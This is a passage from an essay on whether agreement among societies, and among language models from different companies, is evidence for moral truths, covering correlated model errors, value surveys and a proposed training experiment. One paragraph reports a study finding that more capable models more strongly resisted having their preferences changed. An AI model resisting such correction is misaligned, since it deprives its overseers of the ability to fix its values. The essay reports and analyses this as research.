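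Hopster's second step is that societies came to resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with morality. They became richer, healthier and better educated, and many went through the same world wars. His third step is that these similar conditions put common pressure on societies worldwide, by creating similar problems that similar norms often solve. For instance, when people of many ethnic groups trade and work together, norms of equal treatment help them cooperate.

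The economist Robin Hanson thinks wealth explains most of the change. *Testing Moral Progress*, his reply to Huemer, describes surveys of how values differ between nations. One of the two main factors in those surveys covers many of the values that Huemer wants to explain. Richer nations score higher on this factor, nations' scores rise as they grow richer, and a nation whose wealth jumps unusually fast sees an unusual jump in these values too. Hanson takes wealth to be the cause, as it usually is for things that go with wealth, such as roads and televisions.

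Huemer had considered a similar explanation and rejected it. He saw no reason why evolution would make people liberal when their society is rich, and he pointed out that aristocrats, who were always rich, spent most of history oppressing everyone else. Hanson has a good answer to the second point, which is that rich people and rich societies often behave differently. Rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, for example, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. So the behaviour of aristocrats in a poor society is weak evidence about what happens when a whole society becomes rich. On the first point, Hanson admits that nobody can trace the path from genes to values, but he doesn't think this is a reason to doubt a pattern in the data.

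Hanson also tests the idea that the world is learning moral truths. If it were, he argues, people would learn from everyone else's conclusions, so opinion should change worldwide and differences between nations should be hard to explain. He also argues that ideal reasoners don't change their minds along a steady, predictable path, because someone who expects to be convinced next year that execution is wrong already has a reason to think so now. The steady trend that impressed Huemer therefore doesn't look like rational learning. This second test seems too strict, because Huemer never described ideal reasoners. On his account, custom holds people back and its influence weakens only gradually, which would produce a slow, steady trend.

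Alexander raises a simpler worry about trends. Western countries colonised little before about 1450 and a great deal over the next three centuries. An observer in 1750 could have used Huemer's method to conclude that colonialism was morally correct. Huemer would reply that his trend covers many issues that fit together, but an imperialist in 1750 might have thought the same about his own trend.

### What the majority wants

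Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, doubts that liberal values spread mainly because societies copied one another. He thinks the pressure for them came from inside every society, because most people don't want a powerful minority to bully them. Nomadic hunter-gatherers share meat and don't let one man give orders to another, and Cofnas infers that humans lived this way for most of their history. Farming then made large populations possible, and with them armies, kings and serfs. Ever since, people at the bottom have demanded better treatment whenever they had a chance of getting it. If he is right, modern liberalism is partly a return to the way hunter-gatherers treated one another.

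One group's success also encourages the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man, and two years later Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman. The revolutionaries had not noticed that their principle covered women, which suggests to Cofnas that they had been thinking of their own interests.

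His second cause is empathy, which grows as life becomes safer. Governments learned to keep order, people saw less violence, and what they did see shocked them more. He denies that falling murder rates show a change in values. The American rate has fallen by about half since the early 1990s, but Americans didn't approve of murder any more then than they do now. People in violent societies didn't necessarily approve of the violence either. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust the others to stop.

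Hopster's explanation weakens Huemer's case by making the societies less independent. Cofnas's explanation leaves them fairly independent, but gives each one a motive for becoming liberal that would have worked just as well if liberal values were wrong. It also weakens Huemer's point about bias. Belief in equality goes against the bias of the strong, but most people aren't strong, and equality suits them well. Nietzsche, whom Hassan discusses, went further and traced the value of equality to the resentment of the weak.

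If self-interest explains the shift to liberal values, people should be more liberal towards fellow citizens than towards foreigners, and they are. Foreign aid takes less than 1% of the American federal budget, yet in a 2017 survey of likely voters 57% thought the government spent too much on it and only 6% thought it spent too little. If people had simply recognised that all human beings are moral equals, they would presumably treat foreigners as equals too. Huemer expects some bias to survive, and points out that preferring to help the poor in one's own country is a great improvement on enslaving people from other countries.

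Concern for animals is harder to explain by self-interest, since animals can't campaign for their own rights. Cofnas attributes it to empathy, and argues that because empathy evolved to help relatives and partners in cooperation, it doesn't detect moral truth. A realist can answer, as Isserow did about reasoning, that an ability may evolve for one purpose and later serve another. Cofnas claims only that if his account and Huemer's both predict that societies will become liberal, the fact that they have done so favours neither account.

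### A more modest moral truth

Even if Cofnas's history is correct, it may support one kind of moral realism. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, distinguishes two views. On Huemer's view, moral truths are independent of what anyone wants. On the other, they are truths about what it is rational for people to do given their aims, including any concern they have for others. Arvan agrees that Cofnas has defeated the argument from convergence for Huemer's view. But on the other view, people who pursue their long-term interests and end up liberal are discovering what morality requires.

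Arvan thinks liberal arrangements serve even oppressors in the long run, because the people they oppress eventually make oppression too burdensome. This is more plausible for regimes than for individuals, since many slaveholders died rich and peacefully. The theory also gives the least protection to those who can't make trouble, such as animals, unless others happen to care about them. As with the theory that morality is cooperation, the agreement counts as evidence only if one already accepts the theory. But Arvan suggests that detailed predictions about how societies become liberal could give such theories some independent support.

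A 2023 paper in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* reaches a similar conclusion by extending Street's dilemma beyond evolution. It includes every social and psychological influence that has no reliable connection with moral truth, such as fashion, prejudice and loyalty to one's own side. The paper calls these influences contingent, but its objection is closer to saying that they are insensitive to moral truth. If they have nothing to do with the truths Huemer believes in, our values are probably mistaken. If they do somehow lead us to those truths, we need an explanation of how, and Huemer's is worse than those of ordinary social science. For example, the hypothesis that trade makes nations think better of each other, and so makes them more peaceful, can be used to predict where peace is likely, while Huemer's theory can't be used to predict which truth reformers will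 notice next, or when.

This argument assumes that moral progress is real. Slavery may have ended partly because it was bad, as long as its badness consists in something that can affect people, such as the suffering it caused or its conflict with what they value. The argument is only against the idea of moral truths that have no effects and that we know by pure reason. Huemer replies that we know many mathematical truths, which also have no effects.

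### Democracy since 2012

Huemer made one prediction that we can check, which is that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe". It had spread to about half the world's countries, gaining roughly as many in twenty years as in the two centuries before.

Liberal values have lost ground in government worldwide. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It scores countries from 0 to 1 on free elections, limits on government power and equal civil liberties. The average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by a tenth, to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average peaked in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level.

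| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries where freedom of expression is improving | 25 | 11 |
| Countries where freedom of expression is worsening | 7 | 44 |
| Share of the world's people living in democracies | 50% | 26% |

The last row makes the change look larger than a count of countries would, because India, which Nord and colleagues now class as an autocracy, has more than a sixth of the world's people. Other figures show less change. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, still counts 106 electoral democracies among 195 countries, the same as a year earlier. *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* (Richter, 2026) reports that the share of countries Freedom House rates "Free"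 has stayed at around 45% since 2005. But *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (Freedom House, 2026) also reports a decline, with 54 countries becoming less free over the year and 35 becoming freer.

Thirteen years of decline can't refute a claim about centuries, and Huemer's theory allows for setbacks. The data also measure governments, and a president who shuts down newspapers hasn't necessarily changed anyone's mind about press freedom. Still, democracy was one of Huemer's main examples, and he expected it to spread to the rest of the world. About half the world's countries are democracies now, about the same share as when he wrote.

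Several liberal values have also declined at once. Nord and colleagues found that torture got substantially worse in 33 countries while censorship spread and elections deteriorated. Huemer took the joint advance of such values as a sign that people were recognising one moral truth behind them. Their joint decline suggests that ordinary politics can make them rise or fall together. Wealth doesn't explain the decline well either, because the world has grown richer since 2012 and one of the sharpest recent declines has been in the United States.

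### Ideas that spread because they are true

Huemer can keep part of his argument without independence, because he never claimed that each country worked out liberal values alone. He compares ethics with science, where nearly everyone relies on what others have told them. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela agree that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. That estimate spread by contact, but also because it was right, in the sense that people who checked the evidence found it convincing and would probably have rejected a figure of six thousand years.

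Agreement between societies that have been in contact can still be evidence if each society could have turned down a new moral idea and was more likely to turn down a false one. Suppose that societies adopt 90% of the true moral ideas they hear about and 60% of the false ones, and that each makes up its own mind. Each adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten adoptions would raise an idea's probability from 10% to about 86%, even if all ten societies had heard it from the same travelling preacher. Where a colonial governor imposed the idea, or where people copy whatever rich countries do, the ratio is 1 and the adoption adds no evidence. On the same figures, a society is four times as likely to refuse a false idea as a true one, so a single refusal outweighs three adoptions.

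Nobody knows whether societies are any better at adopting true moral ideas than false ones. Bernard Williams and John Mackie, whose views Hassan defends, both thought that agreement in ethics differs from agreement in science. Biologists who disagree usually accept the same kind of experiment to settle the matter, but people who disagree about the death penalty have no such test, so we can't check how often societies adopt false moral ideas.

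Huemer trusts reformers because they tend to be more thoughtful than their opponents and better placed to be heard. But educated reformers in many countries campaigned for eugenics in the early twentieth century, and several governments passed sterilisation laws as a result. Eugenics later fell into disgrace, and Huemer could count this as the process correcting itself, but he would already have to know that eugenics was wrong to call it a correction.

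Hopster thinks that people can change their moral beliefs through reasoning without discovering any truths, because they dislike being inconsistent. A man who loves his dog and condemns dog fighting may stop eating factory-farmed meat when a friend asks him what the difference is. Many arguments for extending rights have worked this way. But the man would be just as consistent if he decided that dog fighting is acceptable. Hopster concedes this, and looks to history and circumstances to explain why people so often chose the more generous option. Huemer would say they chose it because they could see it was better.

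To support Huemer over Hopster, a historian would need to find people who gave up a profitable practice after hearing arguments against it, when nobody was forcing them and they had little to gain. Britain's 1833 vote to abolish slavery comes fairly close. Hundreds of thousands of people who had never met a slave had signed petitions, and taxpayers paid twenty million pounds in compensation, all to the slaveholders. But less than two years earlier, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica had revolted, and Members of Parliament had good reason to fear another revolt.

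## Language models trained by different companies

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to study than human societies. Historians can't rerun the nineteenth century without the British navy to see which countries would still have abolished slavery, but researchers can put the same question to dozens of models as often as they like. Many questions have known answers, so researchers can measure how often models from different companies make the same mistakes. This gives some idea of how much evidence the models' agreement about values provides.

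Language models make moral judgements and choose between outcomes when asked. Their answers can agree or disagree, as people's can, even though philosophers dispute whether the models value anything.

### How a company shapes a model

Companies make language models in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. That text includes arguments about right and wrong, so to predict it well the model has to pick up what people tend to praise and blame. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in one family of models, the statistics of text alone produced separate but related internal patterns for different moral concerns, such as care and sanctity.

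In the second stage, the company rewards the kinds of answer it wants. Human raters or other models compare possible answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Some companies also write down the character they want in documents known as constitutions or model specifications. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes how these documents guide the rewards.

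Such a company is much like the founders of a valley, but the companies share many of the same influences. They all collect text from the same web, including Wikipedia and Reddit. The companies' researchers read each other's papers and change employers, and the raters they hire may work for the same contractors. A company can also train its model on answers that a rival's model wrote, either on purpose or because such answers are now common on the web.

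All three rival explanations for agreement therefore apply. The web is a common source, training on a rival's output is a form of contact, and every company is under pressure to sell an assistant that is helpful and doesn't cause a scandal.

### What shared mistakes reveal

Scholars of ancient manuscripts have long used shared errors to tell which copies are related. If two manuscripts both have the correct words in a passage, that is little evidence about whether the scribes used the same source, since any careful scribe with a decent copy would have written those words. But if both leave out the same line, or have the same nonsense word in the same place, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost copy that had the mistake. Scholars give less weight to errors that two scribes could easily make separately, such as skipping from one line to another that ends with the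 same word.

The test works for language models because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied it to two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm, which score models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

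| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err (average pair) | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if errors were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that matched more often than random | 100% | 97.5% |

One pair of models appears to share an origin. A Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed the same roughly three thousand Helm questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

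Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about five percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only about two points.

The agreement that random errors would produce is too low a baseline, though, because examiners choose wrong options that will tempt people, and two models can choose the same tempting option without having anything in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one option was wrong but attractive. Fifteen models voting together got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model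 got 90.5%.

A test on writing systems avoids some of this difficulty because each question asks whether a given script has a given feature. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 of these yes-or-no questions to four models, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If their errors had been independent and evenly spread across the questions, each model would have had to be wrong nearly half the time to produce that many shared errors. But errors are never evenly spread, and some scripts may mislead anyone.

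### Does agreement predict the right answer?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) made a stricter comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, using 46 graduate-level science questions. Models choose some answer letters more often than others. GPT-4.1, for example, chose D only about 15% of the time even after Ding shuffled the options. Ding therefore calculated how often two models would match by chance given the wrong letters each tended to choose, rather than assuming their errors were random.

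| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The numbers are small, and for Opus the difference could be luck. Ding's method also removes only the letter habits, not the pull of a tempting option. These habits are worth removing but may not account for much. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, a preference for certain letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, but most of it came from one very small model.

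Most of Ding's audit examined a model's agreement with itself, which is not agreement between independent sources. People often ask a model the same question many times and trust its most frequent answer. Across 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, more consistent answers tended to be right, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model in the main study but no more accurate than its smaller version. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

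Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together from how they write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran them through a file-compression program. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately, so the space saved measures how alike they are. Tieman and Markou then repeated this with the characters of each text scrambled, and subtracted the similarity that came only from using the same characters.

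Pairs of models that wrote less alike also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. The correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was modest (−0.22) but negative on all ten. Shared failure beyond chance was about half as high in the least similar pairs as in the most similar. Similarity in the answers' meaning did not predict shared failure on its own. Similarly, a scribe's spelling can show manuscript scholars where he trained when the text he copied does not.

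Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting wrong answers by checking how often the other 36 models chose them. This method can identify models that are unusually similar to each other compared with the rest, but it can't measure how independent the whole group is. If all 38 models choose a wrong answer because they all read it on the same website, the correction treats that answer as merely tempting and removes it.

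### The best models share the most errors

More recent models are more accurate, but their errors are hardly more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On a standard test, each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the usual formula the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models.

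The three models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If they are independent and agree, the chance that both are wrong is under 1%. If they err together 7.7 times as often, that chance is about 5%. The second judge's agreement then lowers the risk of error only from 8% to about 5%.

Hossain and colleagues gained more independent information by adding weaker models. The errors of leading models and those of small, freely available models had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weak ones doubled that to 3.8. However, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was slightly more accurate than the enlarged group.

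Other studies also find that coming from different companies does not reliably make models more independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google model and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba made more similar errors than two Alibaba models of different sizes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, with no clear difference between related and unrelated models. At that correlation, thirty models are worth fewer than two independent ones. The problem may be worse for forecasts of future events, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models.

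Nobody has established why language models from different companies make correlated errors. The study of numerical estimates lists three possible causes: similar training text, something about the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. An audit suggested that mistakes in the key were not the main cause. Hossain and colleagues controlled for how hard the weaker models had found each question, and the correlation between leading models barely changed. They also gave three small models extra training on judging answers to test whether this stage makes models alike, but the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

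The best models may make the same errors for reasons other than shared training. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly the ones with a subtle trap, and two chess masters can fall into the same trap without having learned from the same book. But even if this explanation is right, there is less reason to trust agreement on hard questions, and most of the moral questions people argue about are hard.

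### Preferences that grow alike

In a second test, Hossain and colleagues tested models on which of two answers was safer or better. The three leading models agreed with the answer key only 71% of the time, and their departures from it were again strongly correlated (0.60). Whether these departures were errors is partly a moral question, because the key is based on somebody's judgement. Where the models departed from the key together, either they or the key could be wrong.

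*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare models' values directly. The researchers described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. From these choices they calculated a score for how strongly each model favoured each event. Larger models were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1% of the time. Larger models' scores were also more alike, whichever company had made them. The researchers suspect this is because the models trained on overlapping text.

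More capable models were more strongly opposed to having their preferences changed later. Companies probably did not intend this trend, since a company that wants to be able to correct its models would be unlikely to reward it. Common pressure could explain the trend without any copying, because anything that ranks possible futures by its present preferences will give a low rank to a future in which it prefers the opposite.

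Another result would make a good test for a common source. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly. It is hard to imagine an argument for this ranking or a company that would aim for it. If models from several companies ranked nationalities in the same odd order, that would suggest a common source, much as the same nonsense word in several manuscripts would.

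### Ten models and three thousand dilemmas

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most striking agreement so far. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible responses, each meant to express one of ten values, such as security, power or benevolence. They arranged the responses into 15,000 questions with four options each and gave them to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They then counted how often each model chose responses meant to express each value, which gave every model a profile of ten numbers. The correlation between profiles was 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models. For pairs of people among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

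The correlation between the models' value profiles shows that they choose each value about as often as one another, but they may choose it in different situations, so it does not establish that they share one morality. Suppose that one model favours security in every odd-numbered dilemma and benevolence in every even-numbered one, while another does the reverse. Their profiles would be identical, although they disagreed about every dilemma.

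Some of the options were also better advice than others. In one dilemma, a separated parent is upset that a three-year-old is about to meet his father's new partner, because the parents had agreed to discuss this first. The options include proposing a meeting to go over the agreement and reminding the father of the family's traditions. Most people would suggest the meeting, and ten models could all do the same without sharing a morality. The average profile of the human participants matched the models' at 0.99.

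The contrast with individual people is partly due to sample size. Each person answered only about 107 usable questions, enough to estimate how often they choose a given value to within about 15 percentage points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five different wordings. Some of the variety among people is therefore noise that would have averaged out if they had answered as many questions as the models did.

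Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard values questionnaire. The models again mostly agreed with one another, except for Gemini, and translating the questionnaire into Chinese made little difference. But the correlation between the values they stated and the choices they made in the dilemmas was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. If near-unanimity were a sign of truth, it would support both the stated values and those shown in the dilemmas, which don't match. The questionnaire and the dilemmas may measure different things, but if they measure the same thing, the models agree closely on at least one set of values that is wrong.

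A dispute about creative writing shows that similarity between models' answers can mislead. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind" because different models gave such similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that Jiang's team had compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. Answers that expressed different ideas often counted as similar just because they responded to the same request. Some extra similarity remained, since pairs of models' answers passed the threshold for similarity two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

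However, nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers included a river. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models may only have been repeating a cliché. Anyone who measures agreement about values also needs to know how much reasonable people would agree if they answered the same question.

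### Where the models differ

The models differ much more when a request forces them to trade one value against another. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 such requests and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency.

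This is compatible with the agreement that Huang and colleagues found. Confucius and Xunzi also shared a commitment to family and justice but disagreed about the stolen sheep. Zhang and colleagues sought out cases like that one, so their figures exaggerate how often models differ in everyday use. The differences between companies' models still suggest that the second stage of training can make models differ even when they first trained on much the same text. A single set of written instructions doesn't remove all disagreement either, since OpenAI's models strongly disagreed with one another in about 26,000 cases.

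Models also respond differently when someone pushes them to act against their training. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared one model from each of six developers and found that they differed in how far they yielded and in how they responded, such as by refusing outright or by complying while disowning the result.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his firm did last year. The models disagreed, though those from the same company tended to give similar ratings. But compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models were harsher about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom, and more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience. In nearly every company, the larger and more capable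 models differed more from the human average, and in much the same direction. Huemer might see this as his liberal trend continuing in machines. Kirgis couldn't tell which stage of training caused the pattern.

Even when models reach the same verdicts as people, they may give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral cases to people and to several models. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time. For some cases, the people and models also chose from a list the principles that made an action wrong, such as harm or a broken promise. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices), the three leading models scored 0.69 with each other, compared with 0.42 among people and 0.35 between people and models.

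When models give the same reasons for a moral verdict and people don't share those reasons, the match is the closest thing in ethics to the same copying error appearing in two texts. It makes it less likely that each model learned morality separately from its own sample of human opinion, because separate samples should differ roughly as people do. The comparison is imperfect, because a departure from common opinion is a mistake only if common opinion is right. The reasons a model states also may not be what produced its verdict.

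*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that models drew on a similarly narrow range of values when judging 1,618 real dilemmas. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of those the models mentioned in explaining their judgements, while people's ten most common values made up only 35% of theirs. The models' verdicts were close to people's where people mostly agreed, and much further away where people were divided. In the most divisive cases, where it would be most useful to know whether agreement among models counts as evidence, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

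*Value Entanglement* (2026) comes close to checking models' value judgments against known correct answers. It used sentences in which moral goodness and economic value were almost unrelated, yet models from several companies tended to give higher economic ratings to the morally better sentences, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. This looks like a shared mistake, but perhaps learners could make it independently. English uses "good" for both a kind act and a good price, so anything that learned mainly from text might confuse moral with economic value.

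### Why the models agree

Shared training text is the simplest explanation for much of this agreement. Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. To make sure that models weren't just remembering the replies, they had a model rewrite more than 22,000 posts to remove the forum's style, then asked it three times whether each one seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7% for which it answered no every time. A model could recognise the kind of story without remembering the replies. But Huang and colleagues drew some of their dilemmas from the same forum without such a filter, and they accept that their models may have seen the material before.

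The training text may also have a bias that every company inherits. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training mostly on English text can tilt models towards the values of rich Western countries, even when people use them in other languages. If so, a Chinese company that trains its models on the worldwide web also gives them some of those values.

Similar training aims are another possible explanation for the agreement. Every company wants its assistant to be polite, avoid cruelty and respect the user's choices, which could be why autonomy and care come up so often. Similar aims would also fit the leniency about disloyalty, because companies reward honesty, and Kirgis notes that loyalty often conflicts with honesty. If aims matter, we would expect differences between companies like those Zhang and colleagues found. Agreement that came from shared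 aims would reflect what sells, and perhaps what the companies' staff believe.

The growing similarity between larger models is consistent with the most hopeful explanation, that better reasoners reach the same moral answers because those answers are right. This explanation resembles Sidgwick's prediction about the superior bee. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also agree more when they are wrong, so we would see growing agreement whether or not the models were approaching the truth.

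In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, their internal representations (roughly, their maps of which things are alike) become more similar because they all describe the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Kim and colleagues cite later work in which researchers translated one model's representations into another's, and suggest that similar representations may help explain why models share errors. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values may also be becoming more similar.

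If the hypothesis is true of physical objects, convergence is encouraging, because the world that shaped the text contains those objects. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for morality. The text records what people have said about right and wrong, so a perfect model of it would be a perfect model of human moral opinion. Agreement among ten such models would be excellent evidence of what people believe, but it would add nothing to their grounds for believing it, which a debunker has already attacked.

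A realist can answer that, besides opinions, the text contains descriptions of what suffering is like and centuries of argument, from which a good reasoner might draw conclusions that the writers missed. That is possible, but the evidence would then lie in the reasoning, and examining the argument would be more useful than counting the models that accept it. Ten models would also count as only about 1.7 independent sources if their errors on moral questions were as correlated as those of the leading judges, at 0.56.

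### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers can start models over under different conditions, which nobody could do with valleys or bees. They could train one model only on old Chinese texts, another only on Arabic ones, and others on Sanskrit and medieval Latin. They could then give some models no moral training, some the same moral training, and some training towards different aims. Separately, they could improve some models' reasoning using only mathematics and logic puzzles, and then ask all the models the same moral questions.

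| Change to the models | If agreement comes from shared text | If it comes from similar aims | If it comes from better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, same aims | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Same texts, different aims | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Separate texts, no moral training, better reasoning | Stays low | Stays low | Rises |

The explanations may all be partly right, in which case the sizes of the changes would matter more than their direction.

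Before asking about ethics, the researchers should ask the models about medicine and astronomy. Each tradition made its own mistakes about the body and the stars, so if the models made the same mistakes as each other, their training texts would not be separate enough. The researchers could also measure how correlated the models' errors are and use that figure for the moral questions, though errors about ethics might be more correlated than errors about the stars.

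The researchers could test for leaks between the collections of texts by adding a different pointless rule to each one, such as that it is wrong to lend a ladder after dark. Mapmakers sometimes add a street that doesn't exist for a similar reason, so that they can recognise a copy of their map. If the Arabic model's answers included the ladder rule when only the Chinese texts had mentioned it, some material must have leaked from one collection to the other.

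The most informative result would be for models to reject something their own training texts approve of. Suppose one collection of texts consistently defends slavery, another consistently defends killing unwanted infants, and the researchers have removed every objection to either practice. If both models came to condemn both practices as their reasoning improved, neither shared text nor training aims would easily explain it. Common pressure would be a weaker explanation than it was for the sixty societies, because models don't have to hold a village together or share a harvest. Hopster's explanation would remain, since the models might only be making their values consistent. The researchers could test this by checking whether some models became consistent in the other direction, by approving of slavery for everyone.

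The experiment would be hard to carry out. The traditions were never fully separate, since Buddhism travelled from India to China and medieval Europeans read Aristotle with Arabic commentaries. The surviving texts are also far too few to train a model as capable as today's. The researchers could add modern writing with the moral content removed, but it is difficult to remove the morals from a description of a wedding or a court case. Because people wrote all of the text, and sympathy for children and anger at cheats appear in every literature, models that agreed about these might just have inherited them from us. Removing all moral feeling from the text would avoid that, but the resulting model might not understand a question about cruelty.

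## People who consult the same AI systems

Language models are trained on what people have written, and people now ask the models for advice. Populations that formed their values separately can therefore become dependent sources later, without ever meeting, by consulting the same system. That system is then a common source, like the book of sermons that the valleys' founders may have shared.

### Why the date of an agreement matters

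Suppose that each valley's approval is weak but independent evidence that people should hold the harvest in common, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If all three valleys approve, the probability that they are right rises from 10% to 27%. Now suppose that one counsellor starts answering letters from all three valleys, and after some years people there believe whatever she tells them. A traveller who visits then will find the same agreement, but will be hearing the counsellor's opinion three times. If she is as good a judge as one valley was, the probability rises only to 14%.

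If someone recorded the valleys' views before the first letter arrived, and the valleys already agreed, that record still justifies 27%, whatever happened afterwards. A later record would justify 27% only if the valleys would have agreed without the counsellor, and the people who took her advice may not know whether the valleys would have.

Physicists have a similar problem with steel. Steel made since the first nuclear explosions in 1945 can contain traces of radioactive fallout, so people who build very sensitive radiation detectors have sometimes used metal from ships that sank before then.

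For AI advice, the corresponding date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that by early December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million of them were paying. That is about one person in seven worldwide, though many of them only use it for tasks like spreadsheets. People in different countries took up the system at different times, so each population has its own date. Agreement recorded before then can't be explained by shared AI advice, but it may have other shared sources, since people who agreed in 2010 may have read the same newspapers.

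Researchers already find it hard to collect new answers that are free of AI influence. Schaeffer and colleagues recruited people online to write answers to compare with those of language models. They suspected that AI had written most of what they received, and left it out of their results. Vocabulary sometimes reveals the influence. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites research that found signs of AI editing in up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024, and a surge in words that models tend to use, such as "delves", in biomedical abstracts. But vocabulary doesn't reveal when someone has picked up an opinion from a chatbot and put it in her own words.

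Some later agreement is still good evidence. If people in many countries hold on to a view that the leading systems argue against, they probably didn't get it from those systems.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

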